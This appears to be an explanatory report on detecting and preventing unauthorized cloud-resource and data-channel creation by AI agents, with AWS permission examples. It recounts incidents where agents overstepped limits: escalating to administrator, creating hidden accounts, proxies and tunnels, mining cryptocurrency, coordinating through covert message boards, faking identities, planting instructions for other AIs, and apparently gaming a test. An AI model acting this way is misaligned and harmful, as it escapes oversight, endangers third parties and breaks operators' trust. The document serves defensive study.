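# Monitoring AI agents that create cloud resources and outbound data channels

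## How agents get authority in a cloud, and what counts as creating a resource

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions, such as a command on a computer, a query to a database, or a request to another company's service. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Those tools can now reach cloud accounts. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud rents out servers, storage and networks, and each customer manages what it rents through an account. A cloud resource is anything the account can hold, such as a server, a storage bucket (a named container for files), a user account,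 an access key, or a load balancer that takes in traffic from the internet.

Engineers have for years created cloud resources with scripts, which follow steps written in advance. An agent chooses its steps while it runs, and its operator may learn only afterwards what they were. The AWS MCP Server, which AWS (2026) made generally available in May, lets an agent call any AWS API through a single tool, and AWS says there are more than 15,000 of these APIs. An API is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The account's owner therefore has to prevent an agent from creating unauthorized resources and detect any that it creates anyway.

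### From a model's output to a new bucket

Suppose a developer asks an agent to store a week of test reports in the cloud. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it, updates its state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. On the first pass, the model generates text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here a request for a bucket with a certain name. Nothing happens in the cloud until the scaffolding reads this text and runs the tool. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything executes.

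*Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes prototype agents that managed virtual machines on Azure in four ways: with a code library, with typed commands, with a file that declares what should exist, and by clicking through the web portal. All four end in calls to the same cloud APIs. Even these early agents, built on GPT-4-generation models, needed only 1.6 steps on average to create machines with typed commands.

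The call to the API includes a credential, a key or token that proves who is making the request. A permission system called IAM (identity and access management) then decides whether to allow it. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, the system checks the action, the resource, the identity behind the request and circumstances such as the network address and the time, and it denies the request unless a policy allows it. If the request is allowed, the API creates the bucket and returns a success message to the agent, whose next call writes the reports into the bucket.

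According to AWS, an AWS-managed tool server authenticates an agent's request, marks it as having come through such a server, and forwards it to the storage service, which checks permissions. AWS warns that an agent with a general command shell can bypass the server and call the API directly, in which case the request won't carry the mark.

Different parties hold the records of all this:

| Step | Record | Who keeps it |
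|---|---|---|
| Prompt and model output | Agent trace | Whoever runs the agent; a company that hosts the model can keep a copy |
| Tool call | Agent trace, plus an audit log entry if a managed tool server handles the call | Whoever runs the agent; the cloud provider |
| API request and permission check | Audit log | The cloud provider, on behalf of the account's owner |
| Later use of the new resource | Access and network logs, where the owner has turned them on | The cloud provider or the account's owner |

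The audit log can be detailed. AWS's sample entry for a tool call through its managed server includes the caller's identity, the time and an exact copy of the request's parameters. The conversation that led to the call is in the agent trace, so both records are needed to see what the developer asked for and what the agent made.

### Planes, identities and the direction of traffic

Creating a storage bucket and filling it are different kinds of operation. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* assigns creating, describing, updating, deleting and listing resources to the control plane, and their everyday work, such as reading and writing files, to the data plane. One control-plane call can set up more than the resource it names. When a customer launches a server, the control plane finds a physical machine, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, adds firewall rules and generates credentials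 for the server.

Agents get their own credentials in roughly two ways. A coding assistant on a laptop uses whatever the developer configures, and AWS observes that developers often use their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. A role is a set of permissions that a person, program or server can take on, usually through temporary credentials. An agent on a hosting service runs under a role that its operator set up, and the code around the agent can request narrower temporary credentials for a single tool. The laptop arrangement is more worrying because somebody chose those permissions for a human who would hesitate before deleting a production database, and the agent can make thousands of calls in seconds. AWS advises assuming that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

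Network traffic is inbound when a machine outside opens the connection and outbound when a machine inside does. Egress is the general name for traffic that leaves a protected environment. An open connection carries data both ways, so an outbound connection can also let outsiders in. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an incident in which Alibaba's ROME agent opened a connection of this kind, called a reverse tunnel, that its task had not authorized. New resources can also become channels. A public endpoint responds to requests from anyone, and if outsiders can read a storage bucket, an agent can write data there for them to fetch without any connection between them.

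### Unauthorized creation

Unauthorized creation is an agent's creation of a resource that neither its task nor its operator's rules allowed, whether or not the system technically permitted it. The nearest formal definition comes from Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, who study agents that do more than a harmless request called for. For them an action is out of scope if it lies outside *A*, the set of actions that the prompt authorizes "explicitly or implicitly", and if it also changes something or reads something sensitive. For cloud resources the second condition becomes narrower: after the call, the account holds something that it did not hold before. The set *A* has to be wider, because companies have standing rules as well as prompts:

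*A* = (*T* ∪ *P*) \ *F*

Here *T* is what the task calls for, expressly or by fair implication, *P* is what the operator's rules permit in general, and *F* is what those rules forbid. A prohibition therefore overrides anything the task merely implies. The formula does not include IAM permissions, because a role is an advance estimate of what an agent could need and often grants more than the task requires.

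The task and rules count only if they come from someone entitled to act for the account's owner. With that condition, the definition covers three quite different origins.

One is overreach, where the agent takes a step nobody sanctioned while pursuing its assigned task. Qu and colleagues measured it on 500 harmless tasks in about 7,500 runs. The rate depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The prompt's wording also mattered. In a paired test of GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, no run overreached when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, but 17.1% did when the researchers removed that passage. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark that generates scenarios to elicit overreach, found a rate of 19.51% across its agents and models. When a person re-checked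 50 of the runs in the first study, about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The scenarios also take place in a sandboxed directory of files, so the percentages do not carry over to cloud accounts. They do show that overreach can happen without an attacker or a broken model.

An agent's actions can also originate in instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page, an email or a project's documentation. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that sets up an open-source project and obeys a line addressed to AI systems in the project's description. The operator gave the assistant an innocent task, but obeying that line served somebody else. A tampered tool can have the same effect without influencing the model, because it runs with the agent's credentials.

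An attacker may also run the agent directly, using a stolen credential for the victim's account. Even if the agent does exactly what the attacker asks, any resource it creates is unauthorized, because the attacker has no right to authorize anything in the account. NIST's inquiry excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, but includes planted instructions and uncompromised models that misbehave. This separation makes sense because the remedies differ. Better training of the model may reduce overreach, but it does not stop an attacker who uses a different model.

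All three can appear in the audit log as one valid identity making one ordinary call. The agent trace usually distinguishes them, but in the last case the attacker has the trace.

Misconfiguring an authorized resource and deleting a resource both fall outside the definition of unauthorized creation. If an agent launches the test server its developer asked for but leaves the firewall open, a configuration check can find the fault without knowing anything about the task. The best-known agent accidents are deletions, such as the loss of the production database at the software company PocketOS in 2026, which Qu and colleagues cite. People tend to notice a missing database quickly, but nobody goes looking for an extra access key, because it breaks nothing.

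### Three hard cases

An agent creates a temporary bucket to finish an upload. If the task named no destination and the account had no suitable bucket, the files had to go somewhere, so creating the bucket falls within *T* unless a rule forbids new buckets. But if the developer named a bucket and the permission system refused the upload there, creating a second bucket is a way around the refusal, and no fair reading of the task includes that. Leaving an authorized bucket behind after the upload is careless, but it does not make creating the bucket unauthorized.

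The rule is stricter for access keys. If an agent finds that its assigned key has expired and creates a new, independent one, it bypasses a limit on its access, so creating the key is unauthorized unless the rules provide for replacement. Needing the key to finish the task does not authorize its creation, since almost any key would help to finish some task. But many agents run under a role whose software fetches new temporary credentials as the old ones expire. The operator chose that renewal mechanism, so an agent that relies on it has created nothing outside its bounds.

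The hardest case is a public endpoint that the agent's role permitted but nobody wanted. As already explained, the role's permission does not settle whether the endpoint was authorized. Nor does the fact that nobody wanted it, because a wish that no one expressed or implied is not a rule. A workable test is whether a competent engineer, given the same task and rules, would have understood them to allow the endpoint. If the task was to let colleagues try an internal tool, exposing it to the whole internet fails the test. If the task was to put a website online, a public endpoint passes, and leaving test data on the site would be careless rather than unauthorized. Reasonable reviewers will disagree about instructions such as "deploy the app" when no rule covers exposure. The operator's remedy is to write that rule, not to call the endpoint unauthorized afterward because they regret it.

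### Why a new resource deserves special attention

A server or key created by mistake keeps working after the call returns, whereas a mistaken query ends with the call. AWS's *Secure access keys* notes that long-term keys stay valid until someone revokes them, while temporary credentials expire after a short period. If an agent uses temporary credentials to create a long-term key, the new key therefore keeps working after those credentials expire, even if the task has ended or the agent has been stopped.

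The new resource can also have more authority than its creator. In an AWS example, a user called Alice has no access to the storage service. If she may pass a role with storage permissions to another service, that service can do the storage work for her. Anyone who can create roles and attach any policy to them can raise their own permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue more generally in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that the same authorized call can return a server with a narrow reading role or one attached to a much broader identity, and that the transaction record can be identical in both cases. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the agent receives an administrator credential with access to outside networks. They prove that a monitor that examines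 only the transaction cannot reliably tell the acceptable result from the dangerous one. A refund returns the money but does not revoke the credential.

Anyone who holds a key has its owner's access, so other agents can use what one agent made. OpenAI reports that an agent created a persistent user account on an internal package server on June 26, 2026, and that agents shared credentials and used administrator access there until July 4. Limits on a single agent can also fail as the number of things it has created grows. Zhu and Wang describe four aliases that each enroll a free worker where the policy allows only one in total. A spending limit would not catch this because the workers are free.

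Other actions can do more harm than creating a resource. For example, sending a customer table outside the company once can be worse than leaving behind a dozen forgotten storage buckets. Creation is also easier to defend against in some ways, because it goes through the control plane, where the provider can refuse and record it, and the resource usually remains there to be found.

### The four controls

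Four controls are relevant to this problem. Permissions determine in advance whether an identity may make a particular request. Audit logs show investigators who requested what, when, and with what result. Egress control restricts where traffic from the environment may go. Anomaly detection raises an alert when activity differs from a baseline of normal behavior.

Permission systems, audit logs, network filters and alerts don't ordinarily take the agent's task as an input. Suppose an agent creates a bucket that its role permits, using a routine call to an approved destination, while other buckets are also being created. The permission system allows the call, the log records a success, the network filter lets the traffic through and no alert goes off. Someone can tell whether the task called for that bucket only by comparing the audit log with the agent trace and the operator's rules.

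## What AI agents created without authorization in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case of unauthorized creation ran from April to July 2026. It began on a server inside OpenAI and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and small web applications. Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. Schneier (2026) reprinted the summary of Hugging Face's report in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had the agents' traces and its own server records. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had been working from and matched them against its own platform logs.

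OpenAI trains and tests agents in containers, isolated computing environments that it sets up for each run. The agents in this case had no direct internet access. They installed software through OpenAI's own instance of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, which fetched packages from the internet for them. Some workloads could also read the web through a controlled cache called WebCache.

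Much of the activity came from one test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the activity that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it.

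These are the main things that the agents made, in order:

| Object | Created (2026) | Where it sat | What noticed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on a shared package server | First message May 12 | OpenAI's research environment | An internal team that saw an agent using them, around May 26 | About two weeks |
| Web proxy | May 26 | Hugging Face | OpenAI names no alert | Not stated |
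| Persistent user account | June 26 | OpenAI's package server | Responders looking into an outage, July 5 | Nine days |
| Files in a stranger's storage account | July 9 | An outside company, "Organization 1" | OpenAI's investigation after the alert of July 19 | Ten or eleven days |
| Public dataset for passing commands | July 11 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's AI-assisted sorting of security signals, which flagged the intrusion as a whole | Five days at most |
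| Public load balancers | July 19 | OpenAI's public cloud account | OpenAI names no alert for them; an alert about identities had started an investigation that day | Apparently a day or so |

### Notes on a package server

The first file OpenAI knows of that an agent wrote to the server dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it could not reach. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On May 12, another agent, which needed a protein database file, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13, other agents found such notes and started writing their own.

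The agents could write files to the server using a shared credential that OpenAI had given its workloads, so they did not need to break in. The notes are a marginal case of unauthorized creation, since a small file is far more minor than a server or a key, and writing one is a normal use of a storage service. But no task called for messages to agents in other runs, and the notes grew into a communication channel. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside reviewers whom OpenAI admitted to its premises, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly from the second week of July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

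Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet where they weren't allowed to. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. The board stayed in use, and on June 26 agents were using it to teach each other how to make the server send requests to outside addresses.

### A proxy under someone else's name

On May 26, agents in a separate research workload that did have WebCache found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. At 20:04 UTC they used one to write a file to a user's repository, which OpenAI calls the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform. Eleven minutes later they requested a new private dataset. At 20:49 they deployed a small web proxy on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. By 20:54 the proxy was working as a relay, a service that fetches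 data for a caller that cannot reach the destination itself, and an agent had used it to search Google for the file it wanted. At 21:08 the agents used a second account to deploy another proxy through the first one.

The agents had a working outbound channel five minutes after creating a new resource, and a spare channel after nineteen. WebCache was supposed to control what the agents could reach, but it passed their requests to Hugging Face, where they created an application that could reach other places for them.

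A resource like this one is hard for anyone to find. It sat on Hugging Face's platform under the name of a user who presumably knew nothing about it, while the agent trace that explained it was at OpenAI. Hugging Face would have seen only a customer deploying an application. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the proxy with the July intrusion. The internal team saw forbidden internet access around that date, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether this included the proxy.

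### The account of June 26 and two alerts

A month later the agents moved from writing on the package server to controlling it. On June 26 they exploited a flaw in how the server renewed access tokens and obtained an administrator token. Thirteen minutes later an agent created the persistent user account mentioned earlier. The body of OpenAI's report describes one such account, but its list of events has two, created at 20:28 and 20:37, both with administrator rights. That evening the agents also fetched a plugin, a script that extends what the server can do. On June 29 they ran a plugin for the first time, and from then on they could execute commands on the server.

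OpenAI had a chance to stop this almost immediately. On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tries one network port after another to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the evaluation was using the package server as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

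OpenAI does not give their reasons. A port sweep is roughly what one would expect from a hacking test, so the finding may have looked less serious than it was. The investigation had also begun from network traffic. The new accounts were about a day old by then and should have been visible to anyone who checked the server's user list, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that anyone did.

The agents overloaded the server, and it became unavailable late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and during the recovery responders found the unauthorized user account. They also found unapproved repositories, plugins that could run commands, and changes to the server's configuration. Together these amounted to an administrator-level compromise, which had lasted nine days and was discovered because of the outage. If the agents had used the server less heavily, the account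 might have remained there much longer.

OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt server running early on July 6, with the vulnerable paths blocked and the shared credential kept out of new workloads. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says its on-call staff had identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the board or its significance.

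Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached an outside website again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, and that afternoon they started a new message board, built from directories instead of files. Rebuilding the server had removed the objects, but the research model had been in training while the old board was up. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that it had rewarded agents for using improvised channels.

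### Storage in a stranger's account

On July 9 the agents found a leaked credential for an account at Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that stores software packages and container images for its customers. They uploaded their first image 45 minutes later and used the account until July 13 to store stolen credentials, responses from other services, and attack code.

The agents created the contents of this existing account, which belonged to an uninvolved customer of Organization 1. A control on opening new accounts at any of the companies would therefore not have been triggered. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that one account.

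The agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, took control of its container, and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. Modal's platform itself was not at fault. Hugging Face found no direct network path between that container and its own cluster, so the agents had to reach the cluster as users of Hugging Face's platform.

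### A dataset that carried commands

On July 10 an agent found 14 more Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, checked that the accounts behind them could write to the platform, and posted them on the message board. The next day agents uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's processing servers disclose secrets when they opened it. By 16:07 UTC the agents were running commands on one of those servers through a code-injection flaw.

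That evening an agent used another public dataset to pass instructions to compromised servers. A script on each server collected the instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents never had to connect to the servers directly. In Hugging Face's records, the traffic would have consisted of reads and writes to a dataset, which are normal on the platform, although the volume and regular timing were unusual.

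On July 12, agents created pods, the units in which the Kubernetes system runs containers, in two clusters connected to Hugging Face's production systems. At least one pod had full access to its host machine. The agents also enrolled the container at Modal in Hugging Face's private network, so an outside machine counted as internal. On July 13, they opened a draft change to a private code repository, which somebody closed without merging. In all, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to have been connected with the test.

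noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the reconstructed actions down by day. Of about 17,600, the agents took 7,677 on July 11, which was Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Thursday July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and credits a system that uses language models to sort security signals and correlate the ones that matter. It does not give the hour of the first alert. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had cost it time.

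The agents had put so much on public pages that outsiders could find it too. In *hugging face agent intrusion analysis*, the security company HiddenLayer describes two public repositories that the agents used as dead drops, places where one party leaves material for another to collect. HiddenLayer cataloged 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* traces scripts to dead-drop datasets under particular account names. The public pages were a third set of records, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had to release. They were also a second leak, since anybody who found them at the time could have copied the stolen files.

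### July 19

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, while ExploitGym was still running, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19, agents driven by another unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. The material included a signing key, which they used to issue themselves a new administrator credential. They had not taken part in the earlier compromise and did not need to repeat it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that they used material left by the earlier agents.

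At 12:03 UTC OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related API calls by roles belonging to the package server. OpenAI's list of events continues as follows:

- By 14:43 agents had used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, among them credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool itself.
- At 16:35 they created a privileged pod that tried to attach a copy of a server's disk and failed. A second pod succeeded shortly afterwards.
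- At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account on the package server.
- At 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

The agents also used credentials from the same run to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account, which potentially exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI does not report that anyone used the load balancers or say when the agents created them. The theft of cloud credentials first appears in its list at 14:43, so the agents probably created them after the alert.

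The load balancers are the clearest example of a cloud resource the agents created, and an audit log would normally have recorded the requests that created them. Of the three alerts OpenAI describes, only the one at 12:03 concerned what identities were doing. The June alert came from network traffic, and the July 5 alert followed an outage. The 12:03 alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, but this took five and a half hours, and at least two pods and an administrator account were created in the meantime.

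### The clean-up, and how the two companies connected their cases

In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI's list of events includes only three agent-made accounts, two of them from before the server's rebuild. Most of the 22 therefore have no published creation date, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out how long they existed. The one created on July 19 existed for about eight hours.

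The files that OpenAI preserved from the outside storage account at Organization 1 included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account, which connected the two investigations. Until then, Hugging Face had not known who attacked it, and OpenAI had known that its agents were misbehaving on its own infrastructure but not where else they had been.

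OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely and prevented new internet-facing load balancers from being created. It later narrowed outbound access and expanded its alerting across the research environment. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, ten weeks after the first message on the board.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think it was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Under either explanation, the agents overstepped their authority in what they created.

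### ROME and the tunnel out of Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba had a smaller case in 2025. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the company's ROME model, describes training the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and a score for each attempt shapes its later behavior. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

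The team first assumed this was an ordinary security incident, caused by either misconfigured outbound controls or an intruder. That was reasonable, because a firewall records which machine sent the traffic and where it was going, and traffic from an intruder on a training server looks the same there as traffic from an agent. But the violations recurred across different runs, with no clear pattern in time.

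The team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its system records and the training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that produced it. The task prompts had not asked for these steps, and the tasks did not need them.

In one episode, the agent opened the reverse tunnel already mentioned, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. A filter on incoming traffic would not have stopped it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that Alibaba had assigned to training.

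Neither act fits the narrow definition of unauthorized creation very well. The miner misused capacity that the account already had. The tunnel was a new channel, but an inventory of cloud resources would not have listed it, and a log of control-plane requests probably would not have recorded it. In this case, outbound traffic revealed the agent's activity, and the agent trace explained it.

*Let It Flow* does not report the number of episodes, their dates, or the time between the first violation and the diagnosis. It also does not state who or what was at the far end of the tunnel, or whether any data went through. The paper describes a sandbox system that limits each environment's network access, but it does not explain how the tunnel got past those limits or whether they applied at the time. Alibaba trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts, so even several hundred such episodes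 would be a tiny share of the total. The account is good evidence that the behavior occurred unprompted, but it gives almost no indication of how often.

### What agents left on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

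The challenge took place in a simulated network, but the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. No agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. What they made was outside, much of it on GitHub, the site where programmers publish and discuss code:

- One agent submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.
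- It sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service, some of them with harmful code.
- It planted instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI systems might read and obey them.
- An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with directions for reusing the accounts and files that it had left behind. Later agents found these and used them.

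The count of 19 understates how many objects the agents created. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, drawing on AISI's technical report, says that Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories and 33 releases (packaged versions of software for download) in one run. AISI must therefore have counted courses of action, some of which produced many objects.

AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people or to use the internet only for downloads. No written rule forbade the fake accounts, and the network allowed them. They still count as unauthorized, because a competent engineer told to solve a puzzle on a simulated network would not have taken the task to include deceiving a stranger on a public site. AISI agrees, although it accepts that its own setup contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the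 agent had everything it needed and still went beyond the task.

The unsanctioned activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious submission, and had ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The response was much faster than OpenAI's in June. The detection was partly luck, because the alert came from general monitoring and the agent happened to use a network that such monitoring looks for. An agent that opened a GitHub account over an ordinary connection would have looked like any other visitor. Because the objects were on GitHub, AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove them and to notify the people the agent had approached.

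### Why these cases give no rate

Agents acted without authorization in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. These shares are not reliable estimates of how often agents do this, because the runs were not independent. Later agents picked up accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent.

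The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off safeguards that customers' models normally run with, and both had set tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. ROME was still in training. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. That figure is preliminary, covers one test, and comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own products. Even so, it is enough reason not to apply numbers from these evaluations to a company that uses an agent to manage its storage.

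These cases could also understate how often agents do this, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. The public account of even the most closely studied case was incomplete for months. In late September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used public evidence to add previously unreported behavior, and described agents trying to build tools to get past the human-verification tests on sign-up pages. Most of the discoveries also depended on something conspicuous, such as a port sweep, an overloaded server, mining traffic or a connection to Tor, and creating a spare access key produces no such sign.

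## Permissions: what an agent may create and what the new resource may do

Permissions are the only one of the four controls that can prevent a resource from being created. For example, a spare access key sets off no alarm once it exists, but the account's owner can have the cloud refuse the request to create it. However, a permission only determines whether a resource can be created, which is a serious weakness for agents. What the new server or key can do afterwards depends on other settings, which the person who granted the permission may never have looked at.

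### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses every request that no policy allows, except from the account's root user, which has full access. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. Four kinds of policy limit what an agent's identity may do:

- An identity policy belongs to a user or role and grants it permissions.
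- A permissions boundary belongs to the same user or role and caps what its identity policies can grant. It grants nothing itself.
- A session policy comes with a request for temporary credentials and narrows what those credentials can do.
- Organization-wide policies cover whole accounts. Some limit what the users and roles in an account may do, and others limit what anyone may do to the account's resources.

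AWS (2025) describes the order of the checks. The system first looks through every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request, and a single denial settles the matter. If there is none, every kind of policy that is present has to allow the request. Leaving aside policies on the resource itself, the result is

*Permitted* = (*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) \ *D*

Here *I* is what the identity policies allow, *B* what the boundary allows, *S* what the session policy allows, *O* what the organization-wide policies allow, and *D* everything that any of them explicitly denies. A missing boundary or session policy imposes no limit, but without an identity policy the request is refused.

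The intersection of a permissions boundary and an identity policy can be empty. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and servers, but whose identity policy allows only the creation of new users. No action is allowed by both, so Shirley can't do anything.

An operator can use *D* to enforce some of the prohibitions in *F*, from the definition of unauthorized creation. For example, the operator can write "no new access keys" directly as a denial, but not "no buckets that the task doesn't need", because the permission system doesn't take the task as an input.

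Policies attached to resources are an exception to the intersection rule. A storage bucket can have its own policy that lists who may use it, and within one account a grant in that policy is normally enough. In AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025), a user, Carlos, may save a file to a bucket if either his identity policy or the bucket's policy allows it and neither denies it. If the bucket's policy names a user or one temporary session of a role, the grant works even if the boundary or session policy leaves the action out. If it names the role, the boundary and session policy still limit the grant. Explicit denials always apply, as do the organization-wide limits, which AWS checks earlier. The rule is stricter for encryption keys and roles, where the resource's own policy must allow access.

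Hosted agents usually work through temporary sessions of a role, so this exception applies to them. If an operator only leaves an action out of a session policy, a policy on some resource may still allow it. AWS gives the example of an employee whose permissions boundary denies access to a bucket of logs but doesn't mention stored secrets. Adding the employee to the bucket's policy doesn't give them access to the logs, but adding them to a secret's policy lets them read the secret. If an agent must never take an action, the operator should explicitly deny it.

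Google Cloud and Azure also refuse requests by default and let denials override grants. On both, a grant made high in the customer's hierarchy applies to everything below it, so a narrow grant on one project does not cancel a broad one on the folder that contains it. Azure Policy, a separate Azure service, can also refuse a new resource because of its properties, such as a public network address.

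### Four requests from a deployment agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to deploy its internal website, and the agent works under a role called `deployer`. The company wants it to launch servers with only one role, `web-server`. The agent must not create users or access keys, and must not open public endpoints. The operator sets up three policies:

- The identity policy allows `deployer` to launch servers, to create load balancers, and to pass the role `web-server` to EC2, the AWS service that runs servers.
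- The permissions boundary allows the same three things.
- An organization-wide policy denies `deployer` the creation of users, access keys, internet-facing load balancers and servers with public addresses. It allows everything else.

There is no session policy. The agent then makes four requests:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a server with a private address and the role `web-server` | Allowed | The identity policy and boundary allow both the launch and the role, and no denial fits |
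| Launch the same server with the role `admin` | Refused | The agent may launch servers, but no policy lets it pass `admin` |
| Create an access key for an existing user | Refused | The organization-wide policy denies it |
| Create an internet-facing load balancer | Refused | The identity policy allows load balancers, but the denial of internet-facing ones overrides it |

If the agent asked for an internal load balancer instead, AWS would create it.

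If a colleague now attaches AWS's full-administrator policy to `deployer`, the identity policies allow everything, but all four results stay the same. The denials still override the grants, and the boundary still lets the agent pass only `web-server`. The agent can't remove the boundary either, because the boundary doesn't allow changes to boundaries. Without the boundary, the launch with `admin` would now succeed, and the agent would have a server with administrator rights.

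"No public endpoints" is the hardest of the company's rules to put into a policy, because AWS has no single action for creating a public endpoint. A load balancer can be internet-facing, a server can have a public IP address, and a bucket policy can grant access to everyone. The operator has to know every way to make a resource public and write a rule for each.

A denial that covers only the agent's role is also weak against an agent that obtains someone else's credentials. The OpenAI agents that created public load balancers were using stolen credentials, so only an account-wide block like the one OpenAI added later would have stopped them. No cloud policy governed the administrator accounts they made on the package server. A stronger version of the example would deny internet-facing load balancers to everyone except a short list of human roles.

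### Why passing a role needs its own permission

When someone launches a server with a role, programs on that server can fetch temporary credentials for the role. The launcher's own permissions don't limit what the server may do. AWS therefore requires the launcher to have a separate permission, PassRole, to assign the role. Without this requirement, someone allowed only to launch servers could gain an administrator's access by launching one with an administrator's role. An administrator can limit PassRole to particular roles and to particular services that receive them.

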